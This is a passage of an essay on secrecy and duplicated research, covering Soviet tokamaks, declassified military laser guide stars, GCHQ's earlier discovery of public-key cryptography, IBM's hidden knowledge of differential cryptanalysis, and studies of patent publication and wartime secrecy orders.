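The tokamak took much longer to spread. *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* says the first one, T-1, began operating in 1958. Western physicists could have built their own soon afterwards, but tokamaks had not yet produced impressive results, and most Western physicists kept working on other machines. In 1968 Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, announced that a later tokamak, T-3, had reached about 10 million degrees, far hotter than any stellarator. Many Western physicists doubted the figure until a British team took a laser to Moscow in 1969 and measured the temperature. Princeton then rebuilt its largest stellarator as a tokamak within about a year. ITER, the large reactor under construction in France, is also a tokamak.

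Secrecy explains only a small part of this delay, since the tokamak was public for ten years before most Western physicists took it seriously. Differences in funding may explain more of the Soviet lead. In a 1966 report that Curli quotes, the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the Soviet fusion effort was twice as large as the American one, and about four times as large in theoretical work.

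The barrier may have had the benefit of producing a greater variety of designs. By 1958 each side had a ring-shaped device that the other had hardly tried, although they had been separated for far less time than Soviet and Western mathematicians. When the pinch disappointed everyone, physicists had alternatives to compare. After 1969 laboratories around the world turned to tokamaks, so openness may reduce variety once one approach seems to be winning. But variety doesn't require isolation, since American laboratories in a single secret programme pursued pinches at Los Alamos, mirrors at Livermore and stellarators at Princeton.

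### How a laser makes an artificial star

Stars twinkle because moving pockets of warm and cool air bend their light by varying amounts. The same effect blurs the view through a telescope. At visible wavelengths, a 10-metre telescope typically gives images no sharper than a 25-centimetre one (Thompson, 1994, *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy*). Laird Thompson, an astronomer at the University of Illinois, was among those whose research overlapped with the secret work.

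Adaptive optics can remove much of the blur. A sensor measures how the air has distorted the light from a bright guide star, and a computer bends a thin mirror to cancel the distortion, often hundreds of times a second. The guide star must be in almost the same direction as the target, because light from elsewhere in the sky passes through different air. For visible light, Thompson estimates that less than 0.1% of the sky is close enough to a star that is bright enough.

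A laser can put a bright spot wherever astronomers need one. Air molecules scatter some of the beam back, and a telescope can use the light returning from about 4 to 10 kilometres up, called a Rayleigh beacon. A laser of exactly the right yellow can also make sodium atoms glow in a natural layer 90 to 100 kilometres up.

The sodium beacon is fainter but has better geometry. Starlight reaches the telescope as a cylinder of parallel rays, while light from a beacon reaches it as a cone with its point at the beacon. At height h, the cone from a beacon at height H covers only a fraction

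1 − h/H

of the cylinder's width. For turbulence at 5 kilometres, the fraction is 50% with a beacon at 10 kilometres and about 95% with one at 95 kilometres. The sensor misses the turbulence outside the cone. The resulting error grows with the telescope's diameter to the power 5/3, so it is about 16 times as large for an 8-metre telescope as for a 1.5-metre one.

Even with a laser, astronomers need a natural star to correct shifts of the whole image. The air deflects the laser beam on the way up and the returning light back by the same amount, so the beacon appears to stay still. But the natural star can be much fainter than an ordinary guide star, so suitable ones are far more common.

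### The secret experiments and the open ones

Julius Feinleib suggested the Rayleigh beacon in 1981 in a classified proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The next year, the physicist Will Happer suggested using the sodium layer in a report for Jason, a group of scientists who advise the US government. *Making Stars to See Stars* (Collins 1992) reports that some people at the 1982 Jason meeting regretted that they could not tell astronomers. In 1985 two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, published the idea of a laser guide star without knowing about the secret work.

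The military experiments began in 1983 under Robert Fugate at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. His group compared light from a Rayleigh beacon with light from the North Star and found that both gave closely matching measurements of the turbulence. Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, did a similar test with a sodium beacon in December 1984. Neither group tried to correct an image until later.

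| Step | Secret work | Open work by May 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal for a laser guide star | 1981 | 1985 |
| Measuring turbulence with a beacon | 1983 | Thompson was working towards it |
| Sodium beacon | December 1984 | January 1987 |
| Correcting a star's image after single laser pulses | August 1988 | Not yet done |
| Correcting an image continuously | February 1989 | Detailed design only |

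Thompson and his colleague Chester Gardner made the 1987 sodium beacon on Mauna Kea in Hawaii, but they could not focus the laser well enough to measure turbulence. They then went two years without funding. Thompson began making Rayleigh beacons in 1990, and when the military released its results he was trying to do what Fugate had done in 1983. A French group had also made a Rayleigh beacon by 1989, as Olivier and Max (1994) note in *Laser Guide Star Adaptive Optics*.

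Foy and Labeyrie's proposal seems to be an independent rediscovery, although by the early 1980s some astronomers knew that the military was working on adaptive optics. Thompson describes a telescope on Maui that used adaptive optics to photograph Soviet satellites, with glints of sunlight from the satellites as the reference. The telescope did not need a laser for this, so hearing about it would not have revealed the idea of laser guide stars.

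The laser guide star may not have been very hard to think of, because the shortage of guide stars was an obvious problem. The American astronomer Horace Babcock proposed adaptive optics in 1953. Vladimir Linnik, who proposed it independently in the Soviet Union in 1957, also suggested placing a light 8 to 10 kilometres up, presumably on an aircraft. By the 1980s a laser was a natural way to improve on such a light.

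### Why the military released its results

Fugate announced the results to nearly 400 people at an astronomy conference in Seattle on 27 May 1991. He showed a double star that appeared clearly with the laser system and hardly at all without it. The Air Force historian Duffner (2008) reports in *Revolutionary Imaging* that many of the astronomers were stunned by how much work the military had already done.

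The prospect of duplicated research was one reason for the release. Scientists with clearances could see from published papers that astronomers were about to redo much of the secret research, and Wayne van Citters of the National Science Foundation, which funds American astronomy, told them the same. Fugate told Collins that people had pushed for the release so that astronomers would not have to repeat the research and taxpayers would not pay for it twice.

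This argument alone probably would not have been enough. Foy and Labeyrie had published the main idea in 1985, and the military kept its experiments secret for another six years. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, had cancelled a ground-based laser project that depended on adaptive optics. Fugate thought the release probably couldn't have happened without the political changes. Even then it took about a year, partly because officials had to write new classification rules that satisfied the intelligence agencies.

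Astronomers would have repeated much of the Air Force's work if the secrecy had continued. The Air Force had a complete system on a 1.5-metre telescope at Kirtland. Thompson writes of an "uncanny overlap" between this system and the designs that astronomers had published, down to detailed components. He thought the release would let astronomers build such systems five to ten years sooner. He may have had an interest in stressing how closely his own design matched the Air Force's, but his group had published it before the release, so others could check the resemblance.

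By then, astronomers had repeated a proposal, some beacons and an engineering design, all fairly inexpensive. They had not yet built a whole system when the release came. For guide stars, secrecy therefore seems to have harmed astronomers more by delaying them than by making them repeat work.

Astronomers had repeated more of the military's work on adaptive optics with natural guide stars than with laser guide stars. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) and its partners began developing a system called COME-ON in 1986, and it was in regular use on a 3.6-metre telescope in Chile from April 1990. COME-ON still differed greatly from the military's equipment because it worked in the infrared, where the corrections are simpler and guide stars can be fainter.

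### What astronomers still had to do

The military had tested its lasers mostly on bright stars and with telescopes no wider than 1.5 metres. Astronomers wanted to see faint objects with telescopes of 8 or 10 metres, and the more distant sodium beacons suit these telescopes much better. In early 1992 nobody had used a sodium beacon to correct an image continuously. Livermore had a powerful sodium laser, originally built for enriching uranium, but it was far too big for an observatory. Lincoln Laboratory had developed a much smaller one.

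In some ways, military designs were also more demanding than astronomers needed. A satellite crosses the sky so fast that the air in front of it seems to change 10 to 100 times as quickly as the air in front of a star. Edward Kibblewhite of the University of Chicago thought astronomers could save a lot of money by building slower systems. Sandler (1994) similarly describes the military's goals as narrower and far more ambitious than astronomers'.

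Cost was another obstacle. Thompson estimated that a system for a 2.5-metre telescope would cost $3.5 million. Charles Primmerman of Lincoln Laboratory told Collins that astronomers had not faced up to the expense because they still thought of adaptive optics as just another instrument. Olivier and Max added that somebody had to show that laser guide stars could produce exciting science at an observatory without being too much trouble to use. After declassification, astronomers no longer had to prove that the method worked, but they still had to adapt it to astronomy.

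### Can secrecy protect risky projects?

Secrecy may also make some research possible. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue that researchers in secretive agencies can test ideas that managers in open institutions would refuse to approve, because they can hide the work from their own superiors. They say that agencies that keep secrets from foreign rivals often have this internal secrecy too.

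In their model, a pilot study has a political cost k, perhaps because it looks wasteful or unethical. Putting the idea into practice has a further political cost c. The person who authorises each step bears its full cost, and the other person bears a smaller share x. Let p be the chance that the pilot convinces the manager to go ahead, and B the average benefit if it does. When nobody would adopt the idea untested, the manager approves an open pilot only if

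p(B − c) > k

The researcher runs it in secret if

p(B − xc) > k

because the manager would later authorise the project and bear most of c.

Suppose p is 0.2, B is 10, c is 4 and x is 0.25. The manager approves pilots that cost less than 1.2, while the researcher will run secret ones that cost up to 1.8. A pilot that costs 1.5 therefore happens only in secret, although both people have the same preferences. The manager also has a reason not to ask about it, because staying ignorant gives the manager an expected gain of 1.2 minus a quarter of 1.5, or about 0.8, whereas finding out would mean having to stop the work.

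Joseph and Poznansky expect secret research to produce more radical successes and also more ideas that people test and then reject. These rejected ideas add to the dead ends that outsiders may repeat.

Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the failures with MKULTRA, a mind-control programme in which CIA researchers gave people LSD without their knowledge. Their successful example is CORONA, the first American spy satellite. Air Force managers would not approve a meaningful start on its predecessor, so supporters had the project moved to the CIA. The predecessor was already classified, which suggests that secrecy from outsiders does not protect a project from sceptical managers. CORONA is also rather weak evidence for the benefits of internal secrecy, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made satellites look far more feasible and important. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after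 Sputnik as effectively a separate case.

Laser guide stars fit the argument only partly. Open institutions did neglect adaptive optics. The American national observatories began an ambitious project in 1984 but abandoned it for other priorities, and Thompson lost his funding for two years. DARPA, by contrast, paid for guide star research as soon as scientists suggested it. But Feinleib had taken his idea directly to DARPA, so he was not hiding it from the people in charge. Parenti, in *Adaptive Optics for Astronomy*, attributes the military's dominance to the cost of the equipment, which the Defense Department was willing to pay because it wanted laser weapons. The department could presumably have paid for the same experiments and published the results.

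ESO behaved a little like the manager in the model. It had no laser system in its budget or formal plans, and Fritz Merkle of ESO said the work gained a higher priority after the declassified results showed it was feasible. Somebody had to do the pilot study first, but an open study would have persuaded ESO sooner and just as well.

Fusion fits the argument even less well. The Soviet Council of Ministers approved the Soviet programme, and the Atomic Energy Commission financed and supervised the American one. After 1958 governments kept funding fusion openly, although nobody could promise them a working reactor. Curli cites an estimate that members of the International Energy Agency spent some $56 billion on it between 1974 and 2008. Fusion was expensive and uncertain, but it carried little of the political risk that makes secrecy useful in the model.

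## Public-key cryptography

By 1977, academic cryptographers had reinvented the main results of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a code. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already discovered these results but did not disclose its work until December 1997, so nearly all the public benefit came from the second discovery. The duplication went much further than it did with laser guide stars, where astronomers had only begun to repeat the secret work when the military released it.

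### The problem of sharing a key

In conventional cryptography, the sender and recipient use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. They can't send the key over the line they are trying to protect, so somebody has to carry it. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending dispatch riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and the US government transporting tons of keys every day. If everyone in a network of n people wants to write privately to everyone else, they need n(n − 1)/2 keys, which is 499,500 for 1,000 people.

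Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys. Anyone can use Bob's public key to encrypt a message to him, but only his private key can decrypt it. Singh compares this to Bob leaving open padlocks in post offices around the world while keeping the only key that fits them. A thousand people therefore need only a thousand pairs of keys and no couriers to deliver them.

The best-known method is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. Suppose Bob picks the prime numbers 3 and 11. Their product is 33, and (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. He then needs two exponents whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. He can use 3 and 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. He publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret.

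Alice wants to send Bob the number 4. She calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. Bob calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who factored 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the private exponent, 7. Factoring 33 is trivial, but nobody has published a fast way to factor such a product on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

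### GCHQ's discovery

James Ellis of GCHQ had assumed, like everyone else, that secure communication required a shared secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that a wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. Its unnamed author suggested that the recipient of a phone call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The scheme was impractical, but it showed Ellis that the recipient could take part in the encryption.

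Ellis proved in January 1970 that this could work for digital messages too, in a secret report that is now public, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. He imagined three enormous look-up tables, which the eavesdropper may also have. The recipient looks up a secret random number in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses this result and the message to look up a ciphertext in the second table. Looking up the message in the third table requires both the ciphertext and the original random number. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards.

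Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis's colleagues learned from the proof only that a scheme was possible. They looked for a practical one for almost four years. Ellis says his own number theory was too weak to find it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a recent Cambridge graduate, described a working scheme in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973). It was RSA with the public exponent always equal to the product of the primes. In the example above, Cocks would raise 4 to the power 33 instead of 3, and the remainder is again 31. According to Singh, Cocks needed less than an hour to find the scheme once he had heard of the problem.

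Two months later Malcolm Williamson, another recent graduate, described a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The scheme is like Alice padlocking a box and sending it to Bob, who adds his own padlock and sends it back. Alice then removes hers and returns the box to Bob, who can now open it.

Williamson later simplified this into a way for two people to agree on a key. Everyone knows two numbers, say 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends Bob the remainder when 2³ is divided by 11, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends Alice the remainder for 2⁴, which is 5. Alice then raises Bob's 5 to the power 3, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4. When they divide their results by 11, both get a remainder of 4, which becomes their shared key.

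### The open discovery

In autumn 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a course project on secure communication between two sites that had made no prior arrangements. In the first method that *C.S. 244 Project Proposal* (Merkle, 1974) describes, both sites guess keywords until two of them match. His instructor rejected the proposal. Merkle says in *Public-Key Cryptography* that he dropped the course and kept working on the idea.

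In his better method, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, which are weakly encrypted messages that each contain a different key. Bob picks one, breaks it by trial and error in about half a million attempts, and lets Alice know which one he chose. An eavesdropper has to break about half of the puzzles to find the right one. At 10,000 attempts a second, Bob needs under a minute and the eavesdropper needs most of a year.

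Whitfield Diffie at Stanford approached the subject from another direction. He writes in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) that he first solved the problem of digital signatures, which is how to sign an electronic message so that others can check the signature but not forge it. In May 1975 he realised that a calculation only one person could reverse would do this, and soon afterwards that it would also solve the problem of sharing keys. He also credits a misunderstanding, his belief that cryptography should not require trust in anyone outside the conversation, with keeping him from rediscovering the conventional solution, a central office that hands out keys.

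Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman circulated a paper on the idea in December 1975. A copy reached Merkle, who contacted them in February 1976. Hellman found the key exchange in May, and the journal received the manuscript of *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) on 3 June. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman produced RSA in April 1977.

### How far ahead GCHQ was

| Result | GCHQ | Open researchers | GCHQ's lead |
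| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure communication without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 | 4.7 to 5.3 years |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, written down in August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | None on paper |
| Digital signatures | Not in Ellis's history | Diffie, May 1975 | None known |

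Williamson described the key exchange in Williamson (1976), *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, about two months after Diffie and Hellman had presented it at conferences. Accounts of GCHQ's work often credit him with it in 1974, but his note from that year contains only the scheme with three messages. Ellis says Williamson thought of the exchange much earlier than he wrote it down. This is plausible, since the 1974 scheme is so similar and Williamson called the 1976 note "much-delayed", but the evidence that he was first is much weaker than the evidence for Cocks.

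GCHQ discovered encryption with primes before key exchange, while the open researchers discovered key exchange first. Ellis's proof specified a system in which one person publishes something that another uses to encrypt a message, and Cocks's scheme fits that specification exactly. Among the open researchers, Merkle had asked only how two people could agree on a key. Diffie thought this might be an easier problem than public-key encryption, and Hellman solved it before they had found an encryption scheme.

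Researchers working openly took 23 months to get from the general idea to a practical encryption scheme, while GCHQ took 46. If Cocks really needed only an hour to devise the scheme, most of GCHQ's delay came from getting the problem to somebody with the right mathematics, and fewer such people see a problem when it is secret.

Openness did not guarantee communication either. Merkle first submitted his puzzles to a journal in August 1975, and the journal published them in April 1978 after several rejections.

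### Did GCHQ's results leak?

There is no good evidence that Diffie and Hellman copied the British work. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes that work as unknown to them at the time, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention. Diffie also names the people who gave him key ideas. John Gill, a Stanford colleague, suggested raising numbers to powers, which Hellman used in the key exchange, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth pointed out that multiplying two primes is easy but factoring the product is hard. These specific origins are more convincing than a general denial. The British and public discoveries also came in a different order, which counts slightly against copying.

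The open researchers were less independent of each other. In *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, van Oorschot notes a report that before May 1975 a mutual acquaintance had told Diffie of Merkle's interest in sharing keys. Diffie would have learned from this that someone else cared about the problem, but not how to solve it.

Suspected government secrecy did influence Diffie. In 1974 he learned that the US government planned to standardise a cipher for public use. He suspected that it would not approve one it could not break, and began to wonder how a designer could hide a "trap-door" that only the designer could use. He credits this question with inspiring public-key cryptography. IBM later denied that the cipher contained a trap-door, so his suspicion may have been wrong.

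### Why the second discovery was worth more

GCHQ seems to have done little with its lead. By August 1976 Williamson had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove his method was secure. He estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce one key, although special hardware could be much faster. By late 1977 people at GCHQ were considering applications, but many worried that impostors would make the method unusable. Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history, so the agency may have used the method more than outsiders know.

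The open researchers had the same problem with impostors, since an attacker can publish a false key under Bob's name. In 1978 an MIT undergraduate, Loren Kohnfelder, proposed certificates, in which a trusted organisation signs a statement that a given key belongs to a given person. Web browsers now use certificates descended from his proposal to check that a site is genuine. Kohnfelder could work on this because RSA was public and Diffie had already proposed digital signatures. Ellis, by contrast, praised RSA's use of the same process for encryption and decryption because it simplified the equipment, but did not mention that this symmetry also lets people sign messages.

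Under the disclosure-lag model, all the open work up to April 1977 would count as repeated effort, but only a handful of people did that work, and it gave the public something it did not otherwise have. If GCHQ had published Cocks's note in 1973, the public might have had RSA about three and a half years sooner. If nobody outside GCHQ had rediscovered it, the public could have waited much longer than the 24 years GCHQ took to disclose it. Ellis explains that agencies release such secrets only when they can gain nothing more from keeping them, and in this case the rediscovery had removed the advantage.

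Even then GCHQ waited another 20 years. Singh writes that GCHQ was about to announce the work in 1987 when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*, which made officials more cautious. Cocks finally announced the work on 18 December 1997, about a month after Ellis died. By then secrecy was no longer causing duplicated research on these methods and was mainly depriving three people of credit.

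### Differential cryptanalysis

The cipher Diffie distrusted was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed around 1974. The US government adopted it in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but IBM kept the reasons for its design secret. Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design DES, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that the team knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

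DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines the message with bits of the key and passes the result through eight look-up tables, called S-boxes. An attacker using differential cryptanalysis has two messages encrypted that differ in a known way. DES adds key bits with XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If a and b are bits from the two messages and k is a bit of the key, then

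(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key bit cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key.

The S-boxes make the difference unpredictable, but not perfectly. For one input difference in the first S-box, a particular output difference occurs in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give 2. The attacker combines likely differences over many rounds, has message pairs encrypted until some end with the predicted difference, and gets information about the key from those pairs.

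IBM chose the S-boxes to make this as hard as possible. In every second round, the attacker's best pattern has to get through three of them, with chances of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, so it gets through all three about once in 234 tries. It has to survive six such rounds, which happens about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, tries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the method, estimated that an attacker would need about that many messages. The attack was never practical because the owner of the key would have to encrypt all of them for the attacker.

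According to Coppersmith, IBM withheld its design criteria after discussions with the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith had an interest in this explanation because he wanted to dispel suspicions about a trap-door. But the S-boxes had been public since the 1970s, and according to a copy of an encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, they resist the attack much better than random tables would. That would be hard to explain if IBM had not known about the attack.

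The suspicions had some basis. The same article quotes an account in which the NSA strengthened the S-boxes but tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and settled for 56. Trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key.

### Why differential cryptanalysis took longer to find again

Part of the idea behind differential cryptanalysis reappeared in 1988, when Bert den Boer used it to attack FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Biham and Shamir began working on the method that year too, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. In July 1990, Biham and Shamir announced in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990) that they could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. Outsiders therefore took 14 to 16 years to find what IBM already knew, compared with about three and a half years for RSA.

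One likely reason is that more people needed to share keys than needed to break ciphers. Computer networks and the plan for DES had made key distribution an obvious problem, and a solution required only number theory that any good mathematician knew. Few people outside intelligence agencies knew how to analyse a modern cipher, and secrecy discouraged others from learning. Hellman recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that most of his colleagues called him crazy for entering a field where the NSA had been spending a fortune for decades. They also warned him that the government would classify anything good he found. Such warnings must have put people off both key distribution and cryptanalysis, but they probably did more damage to cryptanalysis, where progress depended on years of specialised experience.

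The design of DES may have made differential cryptanalysis harder for outsiders to discover. They had more reason to study DES than any other cipher, but IBM had designed it to resist this attack. Hellman, Merkle, Diffie and others worked out several of the S-box rules in 1976 by examining the tables, but did not publish the attack that the rules were meant to prevent. The first public results came from FEAL, which had no comparable protection.

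While IBM kept its secret, everyone who used DES benefited from the cipher's stronger S-boxes, but people who designed other ciphers after DES spent up to 15 years making a mistake that IBM already knew how to avoid. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that these designers had relied on ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification, and that the new attack worked on many of their ciphers.

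In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed and published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that IBM had apparently missed. It needs about a tenth as much text to attack DES as differential cryptanalysis does, and the attacker does not have to choose the messages. Coppersmith describes a stricter rule for the S-boxes that would have given better protection against this attack, but as far as he could remember, the IBM team had not used it.

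## Industrial trade secrets and patent disclosure

A company with an invention can often choose between keeping it secret and patenting it, which requires publishing it. Many thousands of inventors face this choice under the same rules, and governments have sometimes changed the rules on known dates. Economists can therefore measure some effects of disclosure across large numbers of inventions, whereas the evidence from weapons and cryptography comes from a few famous cases.

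### Patents and trade secrets

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in the United States usually until 20 years after the application. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, quote the US Supreme Court's description of this bargain, in which the government pays "the high price of 17 years of exclusive use" for the disclosure. (The patent term was 17 years at the time.)

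A trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it. Competitors may not steal it or get it from someone who has promised confidentiality, but they may discover it independently or take a product apart to see how it works. A company that rediscovers a trade secret has repeated somebody's research but can still use the result. If the invention is patented, the company may be unable to sell it, because independent discovery is generally no defence against a patent. Inventors therefore have a lot to gain from learning early what others have tried to patent.

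The Supreme Court's remark comes from the 1974 case *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron*, which concerned synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. A division of Kewanee began research on the crystals in 1949, spent more than $1 million, and by 1966 had grown the first one 17 inches across. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements later formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which grew a 17-inch crystal about eight months after its founding.

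In Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp. (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled that trade secret law did not conflict with patent law, even though it let inventors avoid disclosure. The Court reasoned partly from the history of multiple discoveries, which suggested that somebody else would soon make most discoveries that an inventor kept secret. It added that a product on sale shows competitors that the invention is possible. The case itself gives this argument little support, because Bicron made its crystals with the help of people who had learned the process at Kewanee.

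Companies rely heavily on secrecy. In a survey of American industrial laboratories that Wesley Cohen and colleagues published in 2000, managers considered secrecy effective for about half of their new products and patents effective for about a third. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019) cites historical and modern evidence that as many as 90% of inventions never receive a patent. Far fewer than 90% are secret, since competitors can buy an unpatented product and learn a lot from it. Manufacturing processes are usually easier to hide. Surveys of managers can't show how often competitors repeat the hidden work, because managers seldom know.

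### Publishing applications after 18 months

Until late 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It never published rejected or withdrawn applications. A company could therefore spend years developing something that a competitor had already applied to patent.

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the patent office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Congress gave duplicated research as a reason for the change. Opponents included 26 Nobel laureates, who wrote to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions. As a compromise, the Act let applicants opt out if they did not seek patents abroad. Hegde and colleagues estimated in a working paper that the Act brought disclosure forward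 by about two years, but their published 2023 version puts it at about a year and a half.

"Patent Publication and Innovation" compares 316,563 American patent applications from 1998 to 2003 with their European "twins", applications for the same inventions. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required most American applications to be published after 18 months. Because the European Patent Office had always done this, the twins show what would probably have happened to the American patents without the Act. After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and the average wait for early citations fell by 25 to 29%.

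Very similar patents became less similar after the Act, while more distant but related patents became more alike. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues interpret the drop in abandonments and in similarity between the closest patents as signs of less duplicated research. Their interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a company that has read a competitor's application can change the wording of its own without changing its research.

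The European twins were already public after 18 months, so American inventors could have read about the same inventions in them. If they had routinely done so, the Act would have made little difference. Its effect was larger for American patents whose twins were in Japan, where the patent office publishes in Japanese. As with Soviet mathematics journals, many people were unaware of results that were open to them but published abroad.

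The Nobel laureates' fears do not seem to have come true. Companies that had previously waited longest for publication increased their research spending after the Act, by about 4% for every 16 months of earlier disclosure. The opt-out may have helped by letting some of the inventors with the most to lose keep their applications secret.

### Rejected applications as a measure of duplication

Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) measured duplication more directly in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*. A patent examiner who rejects a claim as obvious or not new must identify the earlier work that rules it out. When that work is another patent, the rejection links two inventors who, in the examiner's opinion, claimed much the same thing.

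The main comparison covers 17,382 American patents filed within a month of the date the Act took effect, all without parallel foreign applications. If early publication helps others avoid repeating an invention, patents filed just after that date should cause fewer rejections of later applications than patents filed just before it. Two further comparisons use patents with foreign applications.

| Comparison | Whose examiners | Fall in rejected claims |
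| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents filed just before and just after the change | American | 9.9% to 13.3% |
| Patents filed just before and just after the change | European | 5.4% to 10.2% |
| American patents and their European twins | European | 7.2% to 7.3% |
| Patents filed only in the United States and patents also filed abroad | American | 3.7% to 4.5% |
| Patents filed only in the United States and patents also filed abroad | European | 2.9% to 4.0% |

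The estimates in the last two rows are probably too low, because the Act also made patents with foreign applications more visible to Americans. About 15% of applicants who could opt out did so, and their patents caused no fewer rejections than similar ones from before the Act, which supports the general finding. A few companies tried to file before the rules changed. Nintendo filed 29 applications on the last day of the old rules and only four others in the surrounding two months, but excluding that day did not change the results.

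The American records of rejections begin only in March 2008. By then, most patents filed in late 2000 had been public for several years under either rule, so the American figures probably leave out most of the companies that repeated an invention while it was still secret. The European records go back to 1977, so the European estimates of roughly 5 to 10% are more reliable.

Rejections also measure duplicated applications rather than duplicated research, which may have fallen less than rejections did. A company might finish a project, find a competitor's newly published application, and decide not to file its own. That would prevent a rejection without saving any research. Lück and colleagues allow for this in their lowest estimate of the benefit, which counts only the time saved for inventors, lawyers and examiners, about five million hours over nine years. Their highest estimate, billions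 of dollars a year, assumes that companies redirected research spending in proportion to the fall in rejections, and they think the true saving was surely smaller.

Even a 10% fall is much less than the disclosure-lag model predicts. At a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, cutting the lag from 3.5 years to 1.5 should nearly halve the number of rediscoveries. One reason for the difference is that many rejected applicants filed long after the earlier patent was public. They had overlooked a published document, so publishing it sooner might not have helped.

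Another possible reason is that inventors don't read patents much. Some legal scholars argue that lawyers write patents to reveal as little as possible, and that inventors have reason not to read them because knowingly infringing a patent can increase the damages a court awards. If only a fifth of competing inventors noticed a new application and stopped work, rediscoveries in the model would fall by about 10%. Other surveys suggest that inventors do learn useful things from patents, particularly in fields such as nanotechnology, so readership probably varies a lot.

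### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

From July 1940, however, the US patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret and suspend work on their patent. Anyone who disobeyed could lose their patent rights, pay a $10,000 fine and spend two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, which covered roughly one in 25 patents filed during the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened to the affected inventions and companies.

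The secrecy orders were concentrated in fields of military interest. They covered 45% of the cryptography applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, and 38% of those for radar. Most orders ended on 30 November 1945.

Officials had tried to pick important inventions, and the secret patents later received more citations than other patents of the same kind and age. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy look beneficial. Gross avoided this problem by using the shared end date, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from 1945 for only a few months. He measured how the gap between secret and other patents from the same field and year changed with the filing date.

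Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not make secret did not show this pattern, so the type of invention probably does not explain it. Secrecy had no detectable effect on government contractors' patents. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, so their inventions may have been less isolated.

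The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. Later inventors cited patents with long and short periods of secrecy about equally often, so Gross infers that the orders prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not cause people to forget the inventions permanently. But new technical words from the titles of secret patents took more than 20 years to become as widespread in later patents as new words from other titles.

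Some companies also left the affected fields. Companies that had a larger share of their wartime applications made secret were less likely to patent in the same field afterwards, and this lasted until at least 1960. Small companies without government contracts reacted most strongly. They may have done less research or switched to trade secrets. Gross thinks they more likely did less research, because large companies would probably have been quicker to switch to trade secrets.

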